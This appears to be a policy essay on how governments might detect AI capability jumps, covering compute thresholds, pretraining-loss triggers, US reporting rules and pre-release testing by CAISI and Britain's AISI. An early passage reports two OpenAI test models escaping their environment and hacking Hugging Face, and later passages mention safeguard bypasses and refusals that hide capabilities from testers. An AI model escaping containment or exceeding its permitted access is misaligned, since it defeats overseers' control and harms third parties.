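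The computation a model uses to answer a question can matter as much as the computation used to train it. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from roughly 20% to 80% as the computation spent on each question grew about a hundredfold. This computation doesn't count towards a training threshold. However, Barnett suggests that if dangerous performance takes a lot of computation per task, it may be possible only in large data centres that a government could already be watching. New tools and better instructions also improve a model after training, and they take hardly any computation.

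A notice also does not cover how a model behaves during training or testing. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) relays a Politico report that the episode fell outside the disclosure rules then in force, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. A training notice would have told officials at most that OpenAI was developing large models, which they could have guessed.

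### Moving the threshold

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a legislature would have to cut the threshold by about 14% every month to keep covering the same level of capability. Barnett expects that a government relying on thresholds would have to keep lowering them, and that the approach would fail altogether if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

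Belfield described the opposite plan, in which governments intended to raise the 10^26 threshold over time so that it would always cover only a few frontier systems. Both plans are reasonable. A rising threshold tracks the largest runs, while a falling one tracks a fixed level of danger and covers more companies every year. The rising threshold seems better suited to detecting a capability jump, which by definition happens at the frontier, but it works only while the most capable models are also among those that take the most computation to train. Kaplan's figures suggest that this is no longer reliably true.

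Lowering the threshold also provokes political opposition. In October 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, attacked a draft federal bill written by Anthropic that used a threshold of 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The word "eventually" is fair, because as chips get cheaper, start-ups will be able to afford runs that only giants can afford today. How much this matters depends on what the law requires above the threshold. A start-up could easily fill in a short form with five numbers, but compulsory audits could be a heavy burden.

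Legislators could instead let an agency adjust the compute threshold. California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have had a state agency set the threshold from 2027. It also included a separate test for adapted models, which applied only if the adaptation had cost more than $10 million. California later passed SB 53. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's drafters addressed opponents' concerns partly by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. An adjustable threshold would last longer, but industry groups understandably dislike rules that an official can change without a vote.

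### Counting companies, chips and data centres

A threshold can also apply to the company rather than the run. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several such tests, including more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development and more than 500 employees in AI work. Efficiency gains do not weaken this kind of test, because a company that trains more cheaply usually spends the savings on more research. Every Claude model would be covered, however much compute its training used. Officials would know which companies to watch, but they would not know when one of them started something unusual unless the law also required regular reports. The test would also miss a small laboratory with one very good idea.

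Reports from data centres and cloud providers give governments a source other than the developer. Belfield proposes introducing them in steps. First, owners of large data centres would tell the government that the centres exist, and cloud companies would report very large jobs for foreign customers. Auditors would then receive regular, anonymised reports on how heavily the chips were used. To check these reports, an auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work. Inspectors could later visit to confirm that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the usage reports were accurate.

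With this design, a government could catch a developer that failed to report a large run, but it is less useful for detecting a legal run below the reporting threshold. The 29-day run above takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would be noticeable in one building but could be hard to identify in a company that also serves millions of customers on the same kind of chip. Developers might also spread a run over several sites. To counter this, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic such a run would create. A skilled adversary might disguise that traffic.

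A company could report to outsiders how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic proposed this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) and gave a first snapshot of its own figures. Such reports would cover the experiments and reinforcement learning that a threshold for single runs misses. They also require defining which work counts as improving capabilities, and companies would have an interest in a narrow definition. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to err on the side of inclusion, so that a company cannot exclude work by renaming its projects. Kaplan's article supports looking at the whole company, because he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research even though most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed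 below 10^26.

### Triggers based on what the model can do

A government could instead require notice when a model reaches a given level of capability. Executive Order 14409 defines a "covered frontier model" this way, using a classified cyber threshold. Such rules cover a dangerous model even if it took little computation to train, but they apply only after someone has built and tested it.

Pre-training loss sits between the two. It measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen:

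L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p_i

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over n tokens. A lower value means better prediction. Developers track it throughout pre-training, and Kaplan writes that they can use it to forecast how strong a model will be afterwards. Unlike a count of operations, it improves when algorithms do.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's main models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A government would want to know about a change like this, and the public learned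 of it about nine months after it began. An official with the data would have known sooner, though not in February, because it takes several models to tell a new trend from one good result.

Anthropic then published its own curve, which included three unreleased models from August, September and November. 凤凰网 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Outsiders therefore learned of a large gain in an unreleased model within about five weeks, but only because a competitor had published first.

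Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes one commentator who thought the measure much better than computation alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the current acceleration. But it has serious faults as a legal trigger. OpenAI measured its loss on text from its own codebase, so nobody can compare the values directly with Anthropic's. Loss also misses everything that happens after pre-training, as GPT-4o and o3 show, and Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could game the measure. For example, a model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable and still score badly on ordinary text. These objections matter less for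 a duty to report than for a limit, because a company has much less to gain from cheating when the rule only requires it to send in a number and would not stop its training.

California may move towards earlier testing. In November 2026, state officials and outside experts recommended that independent testers examine models at every stage of training, development and release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A capability trigger could then work sooner, because testers would not have to wait for a finished model.

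### Reading a notice

An official who receives a notice of a 10^26-operation training run learns which company is training a large model, roughly when it will be ready, and whether the stated size, data and chips are consistent with one another. The official can then book testers and ask for access, but can't predict from the notice what the model will be able to do. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model trained a year from now would be about as capable as one trained today with six times the computation.

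The absence of a notice is only weak evidence that no jump is coming, since the next one may come from reinforcement learning on an old model or from a run at half the threshold. Governments would learn more if every company above a certain level of spending had to report all its training runs, giving the planned computation beforehand and the measured loss afterwards. Officials could then see when a model had turned out much better than its computation would suggest, judging by the same company's earlier models. This would be a warning sign, and it could arrive before post-training was finished. But it would rely on the company's own figures, and somebody would still have to test the model to find out what it can do.

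## What US federal reporting required and what ended in 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls the order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development.

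### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models" and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly capable model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One of the order's three examples is a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Claude Mythos Preview could do something close to this in 2026. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing the dangerous abilities.

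Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, these thresholds applied:

| Subject of the report | Threshold | Information owed |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training | Current and planned training, security measures, who held the model weights, red-team results |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same |
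| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second at theoretical maximum, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Existence, location and total computing power |

Model weights are a trained model's parameters. Red-team results come from testers who try to break a model's safeguards or make it do harm.

A cluster at the reporting threshold could train a general model at its own reporting threshold in about a month. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its theoretical maximum, so a cluster at the threshold had roughly 100,000 of them, the same number as in the earlier example of a 29-day run.

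NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, was supposed to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that companies never had to run specific evaluations or report when particular capabilities emerged. This was a serious weakness, because a developer that had not tested its model for hacking had no hacking results to report.

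The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer using their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to pass on the same information.

### The Defense Production Act and its critics

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president steer private industry for national defence, to require reports from developers and cluster owners. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies section 705 as the main legal basis for the requirement. That section allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence, and its last survey of the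 AI industry before Biden's order was in 1994.

The department explained its reasoning in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). It said that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cyber-defence software already used AI and would need the most advanced models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know how many companies were building such models, how reliable the models were and how well their developers protected them. The department also argued that the government needed to know about dangerous capabilities so that it could prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models. This last argument matters most for detecting a capability jump, but it is also the furthest from the law's traditional purpose of ensuring that the country can produce what its armed forces need.

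Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry groups questioned whether the order was legal. Some argued that the Act is about production, not restriction, and others argued that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI considers both arguments legally dubious. A duty to report does not by itself restrict anything, and Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of "national defense", which now includes homeland security.

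The institute is more concerned that the duty was open-ended. Earlier surveys captured an industry at one moment, while Biden's order required reports "on an ongoing basis". When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected even to ordinary peacetime surveys as an inappropriate intrusion on business owners. His objection does not bind courts, but it shows how far the 2023 order departed from past practice.

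Other critics criticized the Act as a whole. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have turned the law into a general tool of economic intervention. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* quotes former senator Phil Gramm, who called the Act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". No court appears to have ruled on the AI reporting duty before Trump revoked it.

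### One survey and a proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. The department treats the answers as confidential, so outsiders don't know what it learned.

On 11 September 2024 the department proposed to replace this single survey with regular reports. Companies would have followed these steps:

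1. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, email the department about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large new cluster, that the company was working on or planned within six months.
2. Answer the department's questions about training, security, model weights, red-team results and other risks within 30 days.
3. Correct an incomplete answer within 14 days, and answer any request for clarification within seven.
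4. After a quarter with something to report, confirm each quarter that there was nothing new, for up to seven quarters in a row.

These notices would have been at most 92 days apart. If a company had planned a run at least 92 days before it began, the department would have heard of it before the start. A run planned at shorter notice could have started and finished before the department heard of it. If a company had decided on 16 April to begin a 29-day run on 1 May, the run would have ended on 30 May, and the first notice would have been due on 15 July. Detailed answers could have taken another month or more.

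The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies. It wrote that the threshold was higher than the computation used for "all or virtually all models in use", so at first most notices would have concerned future models. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The proposal also dropped the order's condition that a reportable cluster be in a single data centre, which would have made it harder to avoid reporting by spreading chips over several buildings, but it raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It planned a separate survey for models trained on biological data. The order had counted all the computation used to train a model, whereas the proposal required a company to report only a "training run" above 10^26 operations. The proposal's definition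 of training was broad enough to include reinforcement learning, but a developer that gave an old model much more training might have argued that no single run crossed the threshold.

### The revocation and the two unfinished rules

Executive Order 14148, which Trump signed on 20 January 2025, revoked 78 orders and memoranda. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation but does not mention AI (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The order also required two senior White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate.

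The Biden administration did not finish the reporting rule in the 101 days it had left after public comments closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule only as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change the Defense Production Act itself.

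The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed the cloud rule, which would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. That idea came from an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. The proposal combined it with Biden's requirement to report foreign training runs, as the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains. A provider would have had to file a report if it knew, or had good reason to believe, that a customer's work could result in a model covered by Biden's requirement.

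Revoking Biden's order therefore undercut the reports on foreign training runs, but not the identity checks. Both relied on emergency economic powers, and in March 2025 Trump told Congress that the underlying national emergency over cyberattacks was still in effect. The Commerce Department could have gone ahead with the identity checks, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the whole rule as unenacted that month, and neither proposal appears to have become final since.

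### What the government lost and what it kept

In January 2025, the government lost its standing requirement that developers report future training runs. It could no longer use the order to require reports from a developer that disliked the administration or feared its plans would leak. Officials also lost the chance to build a record of several companies' plans and test results over time, which would have made an unusual run easier to recognise.

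Much of the system never took effect. Quarterly reporting did not begin, and cloud providers never had to report foreign training runs. The department carried out one survey, and the government presumably still has the responses.

CAISI's voluntary testing agreements continued because they did not depend on the revoked order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before release, but that not every frontier company had such an agreement. In June 2026, Trump's Executive Order 14409 added a voluntary review of models with strong cyber capabilities.

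The government also kept powers it could use on models it already knew about. In February 2026, defence officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to gain wider use of Anthropic's products. Some experts told the Associated Press that this would be unprecedented (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). By July, according to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

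Trump has since argued that the Defense Production Act and other existing laws already let the government rein in AI. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports experts' warnings that nobody has tested such tools against frontier models. That is true for controlling a model, but the January 2024 survey is a precedent for collecting information. While section 705 is in force, a president could order another survey without waiting for Congress.

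### Whether the old duty would have given warning

If Trump had kept Biden's order and the Commerce Department had finalised its rule unchanged, the rule might have covered Claude Mythos Preview. That depends first on the model's training computation, which Anthropic has not published. If the total was below 10^26 operations, Anthropic would not have had to notify the department. If a single run exceeded that threshold, the department would probably have learned of the run by 15 January 2026, 40 days before Anthropic's staff began using the model. The notice might even have stood out, since most Claude models released that year stayed below the threshold.

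It would not have revealed what the model could do. If the department had sent its questions a week after the notice, the answers would have been due on 21 February, three days before internal use began. Anthropic found most of the software flaws in the weeks after that. Those results would have belonged in the next round, with a notice due on 15 April and answers around 22 May, more than six weeks after the model became public knowledge. An official could have asked for clarification of the February answers and received a reply within seven days, but would have needed a reason to ask.

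| Item owed | Probable contribution in the case of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Training plans | Notice of a large run by mid-January, if it exceeded 10^26 operations |
| Protection of model weights | A description of Anthropic's security, but no prompt notice of unauthorised use |
| Red-team results | Hacking results after the launch, unless officials asked sooner |
| Computing clusters | An upper limit on the size of training runs, with no sign of this model's abilities |

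Anthropic's voluntary briefings reached senior officials by 29 March at the latest, well before the hacking results required under the old reporting duty would have arrived. That duty would have added an earlier but much vaguer signal. It would also have given the Commerce Department a legal right to answers from Anthropic during the weeks when Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's products.

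The case of DeepSeek-R1 requires less speculation, because Biden's order was still in force in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1. The developer reports did not cover DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and training V3 took only about a thirtieth of the threshold of 10^26 operations. The planned cloud reports would not have helped either, because they would have applied only to foreign developers using American cloud services and, until the department chose another definition, only to models above the same threshold. A notification rule for American companies could at most have helped officials judge how far ahead those companies were when R1 appeared.

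### Was revoking it a mistake?

Supporters of the revocation could point out that the reporting duty applied to very few models and relied on the wrong measure. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to computing thresholds, and Anthropic's advances with models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations have since strengthened that objection.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called the requirements burdensome and warned that they threatened proprietary business information. The estimate of 5,000 hours makes the paperwork look trivial for companies of this size, even if the true figure was several times higher. The danger to trade secrets is more substantial, because the reports would have put the plans and security arrangements of every leading developer in one government office, an obvious target for spies. The Commerce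 Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and was still asking the public how to store it. The Act generally forbids officials to publish such information, but that would not prevent its theft.

The reporting requirement also raised a reasonable constitutional worry. If a president can use a general law about defence production to create a permanent reporting system for one industry, a later president can do the same to another. Congress could have settled the matter by passing a law written for AI.

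These are good arguments for repairing the duty, but some are weaker as arguments for ending it. The order required the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly, so officials could have lowered them or added other triggers without a new law. They could also have required immediate notice of a dangerous test result. The revocation did not replace the duty, and more than sixteen months passed before Executive Order 14409. Mythos Preview arrived during that gap. Lawfare warned in May 2026 that frontier companies increasingly understood their models weeks or months before the institutions that had to defend against misuse could prepare.

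The old reporting duty would have added little for a company like Anthropic, which wanted to brief officials. It would have mattered more for a company that preferred to say nothing, since officials can't use voluntary agreements to make such a company report. The Biden administration's version of the duty was weak, but it imposed little burden, and the case for keeping and improving it seems stronger than the case for scrapping it.

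### Attempts to restore a federal duty

Congress had not restored the reporting duty by July 2026, when the Congressional Research Service described two proposals on testing AI models. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, H.R. 6356, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. It mainly addresses discrimination, so its tests would be unlikely to reveal a jump in hacking ability. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 was more relevant, with provisions on transparency and security testing for frontier models, but it was still a discussion draft. Anthropic's draft bill, which David Sacks attacked in October, would have set a threshold of 10^25 operations, lower than Biden's.

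A regulator could also create a federal reporting duty. In December 2025, the White House (2025) ordered the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Depending on its contents, the standard could give the federal government earlier information or replace stronger state duties with a weaker federal one.

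Phillips reported in September 2026 that the Defense Production Act, the law behind the original reporting duty, was due to expire in December. If Congress lets it lapse, section 705 will probably lapse too, and a president who wanted to require reports from AI developers would need another legal basis.

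## Government testing before release

In pre-deployment testing, a government body works with a model before the public can, and may learn within days what it could not learn from a notice of a training run. US officials have had no standing right to information about an unfinished model since the revocation, so they test new models by agreement with the developers, as British officials do. The developer also largely decides when the test takes place.

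### From agreement to result

CAISI made its first agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after public release. On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then it had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. A spokesperson told Axios that these were now "updated MOUs". Memoranda of understanding usually set out the parties' intentions rather than legally enforceable duties. Meta, which also builds large models, was not among the five companies.

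The developer then hands over a version of the model. The version that customers use normally refuses dangerous requests, so a low score may mean only that the model declined to try:

measured score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on those tasks

Safeguards can hide a dangerous capability from testers, because a model fails any task it refuses. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the hacking tasks in a test and succeeds at 70% of the rest. It scores 7%, and an official might think it harmless. Without safeguards it would attempt every task and, if the refused tasks were no harder, score about 70%. The higher figure matters because anyone who stole the model's files could remove the safeguards. NIST writes that developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. Testers also need the ordinary version, because only tests on that version can show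 how easily a user could get round the safeguards.

CAISI has announced no minimum testing period. Time matters because a model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers have to repeat it. To estimate a success rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, they need about

n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

attempts. For a true rate of 30% and a margin of ten percentage points, that is 81 attempts. AISI gave Mythos Preview only ten attempts at taking over its simulated corporate network. An office with a week of access can often find out whether a model has a dangerous ability. Measuring how reliable that ability is takes longer.

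CAISI focuses on capabilities that matter to national security. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, and they advise CAISI through the TRAINS Taskforce, which it convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This is useful because a realistic test of whether a model could help attack a military network may require secrets that officials can't put on an ordinary computer.

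The developer can use the test results to improve its product, and the agencies involved learn what the model can do. The public has no right to the results, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

By 5 May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, roughly two a month since its first agreements. The total seems to include tests after release, so we cannot tell from it how often officials tested a model beforehand. But some evaluations covered leading models that were still unreleased, which is good evidence that officials can learn through testing what a model can do before the public finds out. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, may have been one of those models.

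### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a testing system with help from other offices. They had to develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA would then set the threshold and decide which models were "covered frontier models".

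The NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House, as well as the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, defence officials. The director does not have to consult the Commerce Department, although it has a consulting role in the wider system through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, so the office that had already done 40 evaluations has no defined role. The president gave the central decision to the NSA, which knows a great deal about hacking and publishes little.

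Under the voluntary framework, a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property.
3. Choose those partners together with the government, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can use the model early.

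The 30 days in the order come before release to trusted partners, which can be much earlier than public release, although several news reports described them as a period before public release. Early-access customers had Mythos Preview by 26 March, so the 30 days would have begun by 24 February, the day Anthropic's own staff began using an early version. Counting back from the announcement on 7 April gives 8 March. For the public release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the date would have been 10 May.

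Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the NSA the model for one afternoon would still comply with the order. A company might argue that letting a few customers try a model isn't a "release", or that customers it picked without the government aren't "trusted partners". Under either interpretation, private firms could have the model before any official did.

The final sentence of Section 3 of the order states that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. This gives developers limited protection, because it restricts what officials can do under that section but not under their other legal powers. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right in court, so a company whose launch the government had delayed could not sue on the basis of the no-licence sentence alone.

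### The June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used one of those other powers. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that it was disabling access to Claude Fable 5, which had been public for three days, and to another advanced model, Mythos 5. The company said the government had ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national, and an online service that can't check every user's nationality has little choice but to block everyone.

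Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the likely legal basis for the directive. The Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such "is-informed" letters to firms that sell chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The directive's ban was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner, including those living in the United States. The government published neither the order nor its reasons.

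According to Anthropic, officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company called the weaknesses minor and common to other AI models. It then worked with the government to strengthen the safeguards before making the models available again (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the episode as confirming an argument first made when Trump signed the order, that the supposedly voluntary programme was really involuntary licensing. By 26 June, when the essay appeared, OpenAI was apparently limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Even if the order calls the programme voluntary, a developer will find it hard to refuse a request from an office that has just taken a competitor's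 product off the market, because it may expect similar treatment.

### Whether penalties discourage sharing

If officials punish a company for what they find in a test, other companies may stop offering models for testing. The argument is plausible, but it leaves out the chance that the government will restrict a model it has not tested. Sharing makes financial sense for a developer if

B + q₀ × R > q₁ × D

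where B is the benefit of sharing, such as expert testing and goodwill; q₁ is the chance of a restriction if the company shares the model, and D is the cost of the resulting delay; q₀ is the chance of a restriction if it doesn't, and R is the cost of withdrawing a product that customers already use.

Suppose a restriction would cost a company $100 million in delay if it shares and $300 million in a withdrawal if it does not, and the chance of a restriction is 20% with sharing and 10% without. The expected cost is then $20 million with sharing and $30 million without, so sharing pays even if B is zero. If the company thinks the chance of a restriction without sharing is only 5%, the expected cost of not sharing falls to $15 million, and B must exceed $5 million for sharing to pay.

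The June directive gave developers reasons both to show their models to the government and to hold back. It showed that officials would act against a model already on sale, which makes staying silent riskier. But it came without published reasons, so other developers could not tell which flaws to fix before showing a model to the government. Amid this uncertainty, some in the industry wanted to return to Biden-style regulation by the end of June, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

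The directive may not have been a penalty for sharing. The published accounts do not establish whether government testers, outside researchers or someone else found the ways around the safeguards. Just Security also mentions speculation that the administration singled Anthropic out because of its existing quarrel with the Defense Department.

Developers did not visibly withdraw afterwards. OpenAI worked closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release, as Forlini reports. The largest companies seem to have decided that cooperating was still safer. But a company could withdraw less visibly by handing over a weaker version, leaving out its own test results, or testing less thoroughly so that it had nothing alarming to pass on. Governments could then learn of a capability jump later, even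 if the number of tests never fell.

### The unpublished framework

The White House had until 1 August to complete the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official told Axios that it had met the deadline, but would not describe the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). The official defended this by saying that the government doesn't automatically "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarks and the threshold.

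Reports differ on how much the companies knew. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft before the deadline, while Semafor reported that these companies and Meta had not seen details when they attended a briefing on 4 August. Both may be right if the companies had commented on an earlier draft but not seen the final one. Forlini adds that Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller firms also attended the briefing.

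Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. The next jump could come from a developer that was not included in the discussions. Because the rules are secret, that developer would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms, as Semafor points out, and might not know that its model was likely to pass the threshold.

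The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not determine, including which models the framework covers, who has read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Uncertainty about sharing had just put Britain at a disadvantage for several weeks.

### Britain's access and the US-first request

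The British government set up AISI in 2023, and leading developers have since voluntarily let it test models before release. In September, AISI lost this access to at least one company's models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg.

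The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with what happened in the spring. AISI seems to have had early access to Mythos Preview, while the first public sign of CAISI's testing came a week after the launch. CAISI may have started earlier without anyone reporting it.

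Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release, and wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to reach more partners in the US and abroad. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The request had been public for 17 days. A request from Washington was enough to leave an allied government unable to count on its main source of independent evidence, which matters more than how long the request lasted.

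Testing in sequence also uses up warning time. If American agencies take the full 30 days before release to trusted partners, and Britain's AISI can start only when they finish, AISI receives the model on the same day as those partners. Testing in parallel would preserve Britain's 30 days and let each government check the other's results. The American concern is reasonable where a model has found flaws in US government software, because every additional copy makes a leak more likely. Officials could deal with that by sharing the model on time and the details of those flaws later.

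### CAISI under the White House

CAISI's leadership has changed repeatedly. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, became director in April 2026 and was reportedly pushed out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 8 November.

Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. This could speed up a warning by removing a stop between the tester and the decision-maker. Some people also think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics worry that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because no public rule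 sets out who must receive a finding and who may change it.

CAISI, which earlier published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, has also stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped. The AP contrasts the centre with the US road-safety agency, which publishes its crash-test results. Halting publication prevents Congress, state governments and allies from learning of a capability jump through CAISI, though it does not by itself keep one from the president. It also removes the easiest way for outside experts to catch a mistake or notice that a conclusion became milder as it moved up through government.

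CAISI's capacity is also a problem. Its annual budget is $10 million, so at two evaluations a month it can spend at most about $400,000 on each. Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations rather than new money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funds and support.

In the autumn, the administration created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, whose name uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has four leaders and no statutory authority. One of the leaders, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may allow the industry to set up its own organisation for safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The new task force could bring scattered findings together, or it could add another office that testers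 are unsure whether to contact.

### What the tests miss

Government testers in the United States and Britain can reach an unreleased model in three main ways:

| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Any that opt in | Leading developers that agree |
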